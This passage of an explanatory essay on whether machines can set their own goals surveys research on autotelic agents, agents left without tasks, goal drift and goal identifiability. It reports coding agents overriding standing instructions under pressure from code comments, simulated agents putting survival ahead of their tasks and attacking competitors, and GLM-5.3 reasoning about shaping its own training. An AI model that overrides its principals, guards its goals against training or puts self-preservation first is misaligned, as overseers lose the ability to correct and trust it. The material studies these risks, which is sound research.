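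The new goal depends on the explanation, so a robot that mistakenly infers a power failure will wake the pharmacist unnecessarily. In a simple version, a designer writes rules that link explanations to goals, such as "if the power fails, protect the refrigerated medicines", and the machine chooses from this given set of goals. It would construct a goal if it worked out the link itself from its information about medicines and refrigerators.

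In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) saw much the same loop in AI agents on a simulated island. One agent noticed that a block it threw while jumping went unusually far. It guessed that the block had picked up the agent's own speed, then tested a further prediction, that a throw made while falling would fall short. The prediction was correct. But an agent also decided that a ring flew well because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation contains no aerodynamics.

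### Goals for practice

A robot could also invent goals in order to get better at things. Researchers call a machine that does this *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. Observe the current situation and pick a goal from a space of possible goals.
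2. Try to reach the goal, using a policy that takes the goal as an input.
3. Store what happened.
4. Relabel some attempts with other goals, including ones the agent reached by accident.
5. Score each attempt with an internal reward function, and improve the policy.
6. Update the goals, the reward function and the rule for picking goals.

Relabelling lets the agent learn from failure. If the hospital robot aims for the ward door but ends up at the linen cupboard, it has learned little about reaching the door, but it now has an example of how to reach the cupboard.

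The rule for picking goals matters most, because an agent could spend all its time on goals it has already mastered or can never reach. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe the aim as a self-made curriculum, which moves from easy goals to harder ones and ignores those that are random or unachievable. One way to get this is to pick goals by *learning progress*, the size of the recent change in the agent's success rate:

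learning progress = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

Suppose the hospital robot has three practice goals.

| Practice goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push open a swing door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Press the lift button | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Open a locked cabinet without a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot practises pressing the lift button. It nearly always succeeds with the door and never with the cabinet, but both get the same score because practice currently improves neither. A robot that always practised its weakest skill would spend all night on the cabinet without improving.

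The formula uses the size of the change, so a decline counts too. If the door's hinge stiffens and the robot's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the door scores 0.20 and the robot starts practising on it again. A score of zero can be misleading, because a goal that is impossible today may become possible once the robot has learned something else. A common remedy is to choose a goal at random on some turns. If the robot does this on 30 per cent of its turns and follows learning progress on the rest, it spends 80 per cent of its turns on the lift button and 10 per cent on each of the other goals.

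The rule also needs many attempts. If the robot made 10 attempts in each period, its successes rose from 3 to 5. A robot that hadn't improved at all would show a gap at least that large about half the time. With 100 attempts in each period, a gap of at least 20 successes would occur by chance only about once in 200 cases.

The designer of such a robot chooses the space of possible goals and makes learning progress the criterion for selecting among them, but leaves the choice of a particular goal, such as the lift button, to the robot. Cloos and colleagues note that in this line of research an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as development. Language models loosen the limit on the range of goals. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task in ordinary language, so its goal can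 be roughly anything it can put into a sentence.

### What language-model agents do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each to see which goals an agent picks when nobody gives it a task. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle with a private note that started the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. It couldn't run code or act on the outside world.

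Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- **Projects (7 runs).** An agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in its head, so to speak, and found four bugs.
- **Experiments on itself (4 runs).** An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its own notes instead, and recorded the prediction as false.
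- **Philosophy about its own nature (7 runs).** An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to theories of consciousness.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 were projects and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. This suggests the goals came largely from training, and Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation. However, each model had only three runs, and he ran most of the models with little or no randomness, which makes similar runs more likely. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency within models, because Grok 4's runs varied even with its randomness set to zero.

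The agents also had more guidance than the title suggests. The prompt said they had no external task and could do what they wanted. But it also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that sat idle for ten cycles would have been ignoring its instructions.

Cloos and colleagues ran a much longer experiment in a richer setting. Their agent, Eko, was built on Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its working memory but kept its text files. A program told the agent to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped.

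The agents stacked towers, climbed hills and bowled the rock at cubes. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking a list of its earlier drawings to avoid repeats. Some were idle for stretches, replying with a single full stop each time they were prompted to continue.

The most interesting episode bearing on self-set goals is an agent's claimed record of 50 juggling cycles. The agent later checked the timing and found that the cycles had been too quick for the cubes to have left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle, and the agent itself had set the standard it decided it had failed to meet.

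These goals also proved useful when Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents specific tasks and compared them with 13 new agents that had never seen the island. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the highest hill, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the new agents 3.5. Six agents had discovered that they could throw higher while jumping, which the designers hadn't known the simulator allowed.

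Eko also started with a given character, since all 13 agents had a file that described it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. The researchers tested how much this file mattered by running five more agents without it and with a shorter prompt. Even those agents used a model whose training had shaped its tendencies.

Designers can also supply motivations other than curiosity. *OpenLife* (2026) gives language-model agents the need to sustain themselves and places them in the real online world with no fixed objective. The paper cites an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents short of resources sometimes put survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. Survival had a similar role in that simulation to the tyre-fitting robot's hunger, which can also take priority over its work.

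### Goals that drift

An agent's goal can also change without anyone deciding to change it, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in a simulated investment fund. Each agent received the goal of maximising profit in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any other input. News and messages from stakeholders then pressed it to cut emissions instead. If the agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in the wrong kind of stock, so 20 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

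Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while every newer model showed little or no drift. When the newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its original goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal in the next ten steps. Others stated the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively.

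Agents can also hold on to a goal for too long. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. All these models are now at least a year old. The effect of an inherited history also varied a good deal between the fund and a simulated emergency room.

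An agent that copies its predecessor's mistakes hasn't set a goal in any interesting sense. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of drift that comes closer to doing so. The researchers gave three models twelve programming tasks in a row and ran each experiment ten times. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite.

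The instruction for speed told the agent to rely on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. It did not drift in this way when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The other two models hardly drifted in this experiment, though one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy in another.

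GPT-5 mini seems to have weighed an instruction against a value it had learned in training and acted on the value. That looks more like an agent with aims of its own, although the deciding factor was the comments, which anyone able to edit the code could have written. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions were also somewhat contrived, because each had to force a choice between two options.

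### Would an agent give up its final goal?

None of these experiments shows an agent deliberately replacing a final goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a capable agent would avoid this by default.

Suppose the hospital robot's final goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, and it can rewrite this goal. It expects to make 40 deliveries a night if it keeps the goal and 25 if it switches to disturbing as few patients as possible. It has to judge both options by its current objective, which counts deliveries, so it keeps the goal. The switch would be an improvement by the new objective, but the robot doesn't use that objective to make the choice. This result follows from choosing actions by the decision formula when one of the actions is to change *u*, and it doesn't depend on the robot being stubborn or wanting to survive.

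The argument holds only by default, because changing a goal can sometimes serve it. If the hospital is going to scrap the robot unless it becomes quieter, the robot will make no deliveries if it keeps its goal but 25 if it switches, so it switches. The argument also covers only changes that the agent itself evaluates, not drift or retraining by a developer without the agent's knowledge.

An agent that knows about its training could try to influence the result. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on transcripts of standard tests that they reviewed at the safety lab Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to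 do. The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. They are concerned because the same reasoning would let a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, from elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. The finding shows that a current model can think of its actions as a way to preserve its goals. It is weaker evidence that capable agents do so by default, since the model reasoned this way only occasionally.

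The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that the case for fixed final goals rests on a mistake. He concedes that two obvious objections to it are inconclusive. The first is that people change their aims, but Omohundro and Bostrom can answer that people are muddled and never had a single final goal. The second is that refusing to reconsider a goal may look unintelligent, but perhaps it only looks that way to humans. His own objection is that the argument separates what an agent wants from what it believes, although a goal's meaning and validity both depend on the agent's understanding of the world.

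He illustrates the problem of meaning with Bostrom's imaginary AI that tries to turn the whole universe into paper clips. A bent piece of wire may not count as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. An AI that concluded it doesn't would stop well short of converting everything. A more technical definition would only postpone the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, and a new theory can cause the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc described.

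This part of the argument is convincing but limited, because a machine can reinterpret a goal without giving it up. A robot that learns that "the ward" has moved upstairs still delivers to the ward. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a machine far more capable than people would interpret the words of its goal, so in practice the machine would decide what the goal is.

He also argues that a general intelligence would understand that goals need some justification, and so would keep only those that seemed valid in the light of values it recognised. He expects this whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

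The weak step is from understanding to acting. A machine could learn everything people have written about justification, and predict exactly which goals they would call pointless, without changing any of its choices. In the decision formula, that knowledge would be part of the model *M*, but the choice would still depend on *u*. It would change the machine's goal only if *u* already gave some weight to being justified. In that case, dropping an unjustified goal would serve a deeper one, and Omohundro and Bostrom could accept this.

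Totschnig could reply that a general intelligence needn't have a separate *u*, and recent language models support his case. Engineers don't give a language model an explicit objective to consult when it acts. The model learns from human writing, which is full of people questioning their aims, and it may have learned to respond to such questions as people do. GPT-5 mini's preference for security over its instructions is a small example of a learned value overriding an assigned aim. Totschnig's prediction is therefore more plausible for agents like these than for a machine that follows the formula exactly. Nobody has yet shown that such an agent would revise its deepest aims and keep the revised ones.

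### Who supplied the criterion?

The philosophers Paul Formosa, Inês Hipólito and Thomas Montefiore argued in 2025 that today's AI systems lack real autonomy, because they work within objectives set in advance and can't reflect critically on them. The first objection doesn't fit Eko well, since nobody programmed in a juggling record as a goal. The second applies better, because although Eko checked whether it had met its own standard for juggling, nothing in the episode shows it asking whether juggling was worth the time.

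There is a more general argument that no machine could ever set its own goals. It runs as follows:

1. A machine that chooses a goal does so by some criterion, unless it picks at random.
2. If it also chose the criterion, it must have used a further criterion to do so.
3. The chain can't go back forever, so it ends in a criterion that the machine didn't choose.
4. Someone else supplied that criterion.
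5. So the machine's goals are ultimately someone else's.

The steps up to the third seem right, and they describe every mechanism above. The practising robot's chain ends in learning progress, the tyre-fitting robot's in its three motivations, and Eko's in a text file and a trained model. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds the same in AI systems for open-ended scientific discovery. These systems generate subgoals within a task, but people supply the frame and it stays fixed. AutoDiscovery comes closest to an exception because it picks its own research questions, though only within datasets that people give it.

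Luck and d'Inverno hoped to end the chain by calling motivations "non-derivative", meaning not derived from any other goal. But a motivation can be basic for the robot and still be somebody's decision. They accept this in a short later paper, *Autonomy*. If autonomy means generating one's own goals, they argue, nobody can control it from outside, but designers can still guide an agent through the motivations they build into it.

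Most of this argument applies to people too. Genes and upbringing give a child the preferences behind its first choices, and every later choice builds on them. If an unchosen starting point rules out autonomy, nobody has ever been autonomous. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. Someone who accepts that conclusion can't treat it as a shortcoming of machines in particular.

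One reply is that an engineer intended the robot to value learning progress, whereas nobody intended people to have the preferences evolution gave them. But parents and teachers also have intentions, and a woman whose parents deliberately raised her to love music can still decide for herself to become a violinist. And a language model has many tendencies that no developer intended. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI didn't set out to make models that respond to free time by starting projects.

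An agent's autonomy arguably depends less on where its values came from than on its ability to question and revise them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. People can also use one value to question another. Someone may give up an ambition because pursuing it would be dishonest, and years later become less blunt out of kindness. These values all came from somewhere, but the person can revise many of them over time.

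This reply preserves human autonomy without ruling out machine autonomy, and it makes autonomy about goals a matter of degree. A robot that can only compare the strengths of three motivations has very little. An agent that can examine and tighten its own standards, as Eko did, has somewhat more. It would have much more if it could question the aims behind those standards and if it still acted on its conclusions long afterwards.

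The regress argument therefore fails to show that machines can't set their own goals, but its fourth step identifies a practical difference between machines. The practising robot's criterion is a line of code that an engineer can read and replace. Eko's curiosity is partly in a text file that anyone with access can edit, and partly in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can yet read it directly.

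## Can the three kinds of decision be told apart in a real system?

If an engineer has stored a machine's objective, world model and list of actions in separate files, anyone with access can read them. Otherwise an observer has to infer them from what the machine does, and many combinations of objective and world model lead to the same behaviour.

### Two robots that make the same choices

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot. The first still puts the chance of a blockage on route A at 0.3 and counts every minute equally, so it expects route A to cost 7 minutes and route B to cost 8. The second puts the chance at 0.6. It also counts each minute as half a minute when something blocks route A and as 1.75 minutes when the route is clear, perhaps because its designer thought nurses would forgive a delay if they could see the reason. Its expected costs are

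Route A: 0.4 × (1.75 × 4) + 0.6 × (0.5 × 14) = 2.8 + 4.2 = 7

Route B: 0.4 × (1.75 × 8) + 0.6 × (0.5 × 8) = 5.6 + 2.4 = 8

Both robots take route A. They would also make the same choice between any other routes, whatever the travel times, because the second robot's weights cancel out its different probabilities (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7). An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell which robot expected more blockages.

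The same trick works for any agent that maximises expected value. Let P be the agent's probabilities for the possible states, and let Q be any other distribution that gives some probability to each of the same states. Then

sum over *s* of P(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *o*) = sum over *s* of Q(*s*) × [ *u*(*s*, *o*) × P(*s*) / Q(*s*) ]

Here *o* is the outcome of the agent's action in state *s*. The right-hand side describes an agent that has different beliefs and a different objective but makes identical choices. Its objective is a *state-dependent utility*, in which the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) analysed the problem in *State-Dependent Utilities*.

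Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seems to contradict this, but it assumes that each outcome has the same value in every state and doesn't derive this from the agent's choices. Under that assumption, if an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability distribution, paired with a utility function, represents them. Without the assumption, the distribution isn't unique. The axioms can't rule out the second robot, because it ranks the available actions exactly as the first one does.

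New evidence doesn't necessarily distinguish the two robots. If the camera on route A raises its alarm, Bayes' rule multiplies both robots' probabilities by the same factors before rescaling them. The weights still cancel, and both robots switch to route B.

### When the planning is unknown too

Both robots minimise expected cost. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop even that assumption. They were studying how a machine could infer human preferences from behaviour, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe the agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes any biases. Their observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so watching longer would not help. Every reward function is still consistent with that policy, because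 for each one there is a planner that produces it.

For a robot that always takes the fastest route, the possible explanations include these:

- It values speed and plans well.
- It values delay and plans as badly as possible.
- It values nothing, and its planner produces the same moves whatever the reward.
- It values each of those particular moves for its own sake and never looks further ahead.

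Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Changing the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs. The last two need little more than a copy of the policy, which makes them about as short as an explanation can be, because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy.

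A sensible account of a person's preferences is probably longer, because it also has to specify which choices were mistakes. For example, it would have to cover how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. The other steps hold for programming languages in which operations such as swapping a sign are short to write.

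The swapped signs matter less for a machine than they might seem to. An engineer can write "maximise minus the minutes" or "minimise the minutes", and nobody would think the goal of the second program was to cause delay. The difference becomes serious if somebody copies the inferred reward into another machine with a different planner, which might then increase delay effectively.

Even knowing the general type of planner may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents that don't discount the future at a constant rate, such as people who care a lot about getting money today instead of tomorrow but not about getting it in 100 days instead of 101. They prove that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their preferences to work out which policy would serve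 those preferences best.

### What assumptions and experiments can settle

People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and call these "normative assumptions". Such assumptions are easier to justify for a machine whose builders kept good records. The hospital, for example, could rule out the second robot's strange weights by asking the manufacturer.

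Strong assumptions still leave gaps, however. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI chooses the best action by its own model, that the observer knows what it is maximising, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two models that fit all the data on ordinary patients but disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The models' equations give these chances of a good outcome:

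| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients can't tell which model it has, and so can't predict what it will prescribe to someone on the second drug. In other cases the data do rule out some choices, especially when the new situation was already common among the old ones. Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can extract an agent's world model from its choices. Their theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes the outsider can set the agent a wide range of goals.

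Experiments can also separate the two hospital robots, but only if they change the right thing.

| Change | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| The camera alarm sounds | takes route B | takes route B |
| The hospital opens route C, which always takes 6 minutes | takes route C | takes route C |
| Staff set the chance of a blockage to 0.5 in both robots | takes route B | takes route A |
| A porter offers to make sure route A is clear, which takes 1 minute | accepts | declines |
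| Staff make both robots count every minute equally | takes route A | takes route B |

With the chance set to 0.5, the first robot expects route A to cost 9 and route B to cost 8, while the second expects A to cost 7 and B to cost 9. The porter's offer cuts the first robot's expected cost from 7 to 5. It raises the second robot's from 7 to 8.75, because every minute counts for more when the route is clear. Adding an action helps tell the robots apart only if it affects something they disagree about, as the porter's offer does. The new route doesn't help, because it changes neither the probabilities nor the weights.

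How easy these experiments are depends on how the machine represents its beliefs and goals. They are easy on a robot with a setting for *p*, but nobody can set one of a language model's beliefs to 0.5 with the same confidence.

### Preferences written as probabilities

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that some researchers use to build artificial agents, seems to remove the line between beliefs and goals by writing both as probabilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, explain that such an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world, and also "prior preferences", which are probabilities for what it will observe. An agent that prefers to be on time gives a high prior probability to observing that it is on time. It then chooses the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*, which in a common form is

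G(π) = −E_π[ ln C(*o*) ] − expected information gain

C(*o*) is the preferred probability of observation *o*. The average is over the observations the agent predicts under π. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state.

Suppose the first hospital robot works this way and has a 10-minute deadline, with C = 0.9 for being on time and 0.1 for being late. Route A meets the deadline 70 per cent of the time and route B always does. Before counting the value of information, route A scores 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76, and route B scores 0.105. On route A the robot would also learn whether something is blocking it, which lowers that route's score by 0.61 to 0.15. The robot still takes route B, which has the lower score. With a weaker preference, 0.8 for being on time, route A would score 0.03 and route B 0.22, so the robot would take route A, partly to find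 out whether it was clear.

The 0.9 expresses the robot's preference for being on time. Its forecast is separate: it predicts that it will be on time 70 per cent of the time by route A, and an alarm from the camera would lower that prediction without changing C. The logarithm of C serves as *u*, so active inference keeps the distinction between beliefs and goals but moves it inside the model. Wilson and colleagues also hold that the distinction survives, though they note that others want to reduce both to a single class of expectations. An agent that used one set of probabilities for both beliefs and goals would have trouble representing that it will probably be late and would prefer not to be.

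The distinction would become less clear if the robot updated C from its own experience. After a month of late deliveries, it might come to prefer late deliveries as well as expect them.

The theory is also so general that it fits systems with no goals. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) points out that researchers can model two swinging pendulums as if each were inferring the hidden state of the other, but that this is only a description. Modelling a system as having beliefs and preferences doesn't show that it has parts corresponding to them.

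### One network, no separate parts

When engineers train a neural network *end to end*, they adjust all its weights together to improve a single score. This process doesn't require the network to store its goal and its world model separately.

The hospital robot that learned its routes by Q-learning has the same problem on a small scale. Its value of −10 for going east combines the travel times, the chances of a blockage and the designer's decision to penalise minutes. If the value drops to −12, the corridor may have become slower or the designer may have raised the penalty, and the number alone doesn't show which. The robot would have to relearn its values if its goal changed, just as it would if a corridor closed.

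A language model can accept a new goal without retraining, because the goal is part of the text it receives. The goal is therefore separate at the input, though it may not be separate inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small mazes that it could see in full. Arghal, Chen and colleagues trained *probes*, small networks that read the model's internal activity, to reconstruct its map of the maze. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed the agent and its target less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes.

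Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the target. But a maze often has more than one good move, so some matches would occur by chance, which weakens the evidence. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did.

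In another experiment, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have had a leftover goal of collecting keys, or a false belief that the key would be useful later. Its moves fit both explanations, much as the two hospital robots' choices do.

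The map and the plan were also hard to separate inside the network. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy at reading the next move rose from 42% to 66%. When the researchers replaced parts of the internal activity to move the agent or the target on the model's map, the model's choices changed only if the activity was replaced in every layer at once. These trials were preliminary, and a better method might find a more compact map. For now, researchers can read some of this model's beliefs but can't reliably edit one without affecting anything else.

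### Systems that make only some of the decisions

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by building the parts separately. One useful division is into goals, situational awareness (an understanding of the circumstances), planning capacity (the ability to find actions that serve the goals) and implementation capacity (the ability to carry them out). Situational awareness corresponds to the world model. Action selection is split into planning and implementation because often one system works out what to do and another does it. A satnav, for example, plans the route, while the driver chooses the destination and steers.

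Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three kinds of system. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts in the world indefinitely to pursue a broad goal. An oracle mainly decides how to model the world, and its only actions are its answers. A genie also selects actions and subgoals for one command at a time, and a sovereign does so for as long as it runs. Even a sovereign need not choose its final goal, because its makers could set it in advance.

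How the machine is used also matters. If someone asks an oracle every minute what to do next and always obeys, the person and the oracle together behave much like a genie.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent design related to the oracle, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the things a system can do. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give probabilities. In the decision formula, it would supply *M*, and someone else would have to supply *u* and π.

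Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and report back what happened. They therefore also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The agent selects the action, and the predictor forecasts its effects before anyone installs the patch. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a decision about goals.

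### Would a strong planner have goals of its own?

This division of labour works only if the part that predicts or plans has no goals of its own. In principle it doesn't need any, since a chess coach can work out Black's best plan without wanting Black to win. But a network that learns from human writing may pick up people's drives along with their knowledge, and reinforcement learning may also give a system goals, because it rewards the system for the effects of what it does.

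Prediction can also give a system a reason to interfere. The 2025 paper points out that an AI trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. A predictor may even have a choice between two accurate forecasts. If it announces that the pharmacy will run out of a drug, the wards stockpile the drug and the pharmacy runs out. If it announces that there is plenty, nobody stockpiles and the supply lasts. Both forecasts would come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to announce.

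In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to deal with these problems through training. They never reward their predictor for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so a text in which somebody begs to stay alive is evidence about the writer, not an example to copy. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, separate code that people can inspect chooses between them.

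The paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The researchers group possible predictors by how well they score in training. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

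Those two figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such errors, but they don't measure either factor for a real system. They also specify what converting the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. They accept that a network could contain knowledge it can't put into words, and their proof doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The design gives good reason to expect that the predictor would have no goals, but nobody has yet shown this for a very capable one.

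### A test for a coding agent

For an agent that nobody can take apart, the most practical test is to change one thing at a time:

1. **Change the instruction**, and keep the evidence and permitted actions the same. If the agent pursues the new aim, the instruction was supplying its goal. If it resists, part of its goal may come from somewhere else.
2. **Change the evidence** by giving the agent a new fact with no request attached. An agent that relies on a model of its situation should find a different way to serve the same goal.
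3. **Change the permitted actions.** If the agent loses a tool and builds a substitute, it is constructing actions. If it stops or picks another tool from its list, it may only be choosing from a given set.

Saebo and colleagues came close to running the first two parts on coding agents by varying the standing instruction and the comments in the code separately. In one experiment, the instruction told the agent to pass on user records without removing personal details, so that the data would be more useful. GPT-5 mini obeyed this instruction when there were no comments but broke it nearly every time when comments argued for privacy, so the comments made the difference.

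It is less clear whether the comments appealed to a goal or changed a belief. The strongest comment was a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem, that the company could face large fines, and that developers must anonymise all user data immediately. It gave the agent facts about the law, evidence about what its employer now wanted, and a new order. GPT-5 mini may value privacy for its own sake, or it may have concluded that the original instruction was out of date.

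Comments that argued against privacy hardly changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour, which is evidence for a learned value. But a notice demanding more privacy is more believable than one demanding less, and that could also explain this result. A cleaner test would tell the agent only one new fact, that every record in the dataset is artificial. An agent that wanted to protect real people could then follow the instruction, so an agent that still removed the details would be following something more like a fixed rule.

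The test also has to allow for mistakes. In another experiment, agents were instructed to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to do this, even without comments against it. A second AI model searched the transcripts for deliberate violations and didn't find a matching pattern, so the agents may have lost track of the instruction. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the same action could come from a different goal or from poor planning.

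Saebo and colleagues did not vary the permitted actions. A next step would be to let the agent ask the user which rule applies. An agent that asked would probably be unsure what the user wanted, while overriding the instruction without asking would be stronger evidence of a separate aim.

The table gives a provisional autonomy profile for a typical coding agent that gets a task from a user and can read and edit files and run commands.

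| Decision | Grade | Reason | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | fixed, for the final goal | The user supplies the task, and the agent constructs only subgoals, such as reproducing a fault. | Learned values such as privacy may act as further goals, or the agent may only be guessing what the user wants. |
| World model | constructed | The agent can form an explanation of a fault that nobody listed for it. | The explanation it writes down may not be the one that guides its edits. |
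| Actions | constructed | The agent can write and run programs that nobody supplied. | Saebo and colleagues' experiments don't show how it would respond to losing a tool. |

The grade for goals is the least certain of the three, and it may differ between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without pressure from comments. Under that pressure, it moved towards privacy and security in two of the three pairs of experiments. When Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy, it wrote to the user that it was leaving personal details in to preserve the data. The profile also depends on the software around the model. If the same model could only approve or reject changes that other people had written, its grade for actions would drop to "chosen from a given set".

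## Can the three be ranked by complexity?

Selecting actions, choosing a world model and setting goals cannot be ranked by complexity if complexity means computing time, because each kind of decision includes easy problems, very hard ones and some that no computer can solve. This runs against the natural guess that selecting actions is the simplest, choosing a world model is harder and setting goals is the hardest. If that ranking were right, a machine that set its own goals would be more advanced than one that only planned, however well it planned.

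### What "complexity" can mean

Complexity can also mean how much data a machine needs, how long a description has to be, or how much work engineers must do. These measures often give different answers. If the true chance of a blockage is about 0.3, the hospital robot needs roughly 320 trips along route A to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Those trips could take months, but calculating the estimate takes a single division. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (2017) similarly distinguishes the number of observations an agent needs to find a good policy from the time a computer needs to calculate it.

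Solomonoff's prior can be defined in one line, yet no computer can calculate it. Engineering effort also follows its own pattern. Chess demands a great deal of planning, but a chess program beat the world champion in 1997, more than twenty years before driverless taxis began carrying the public.

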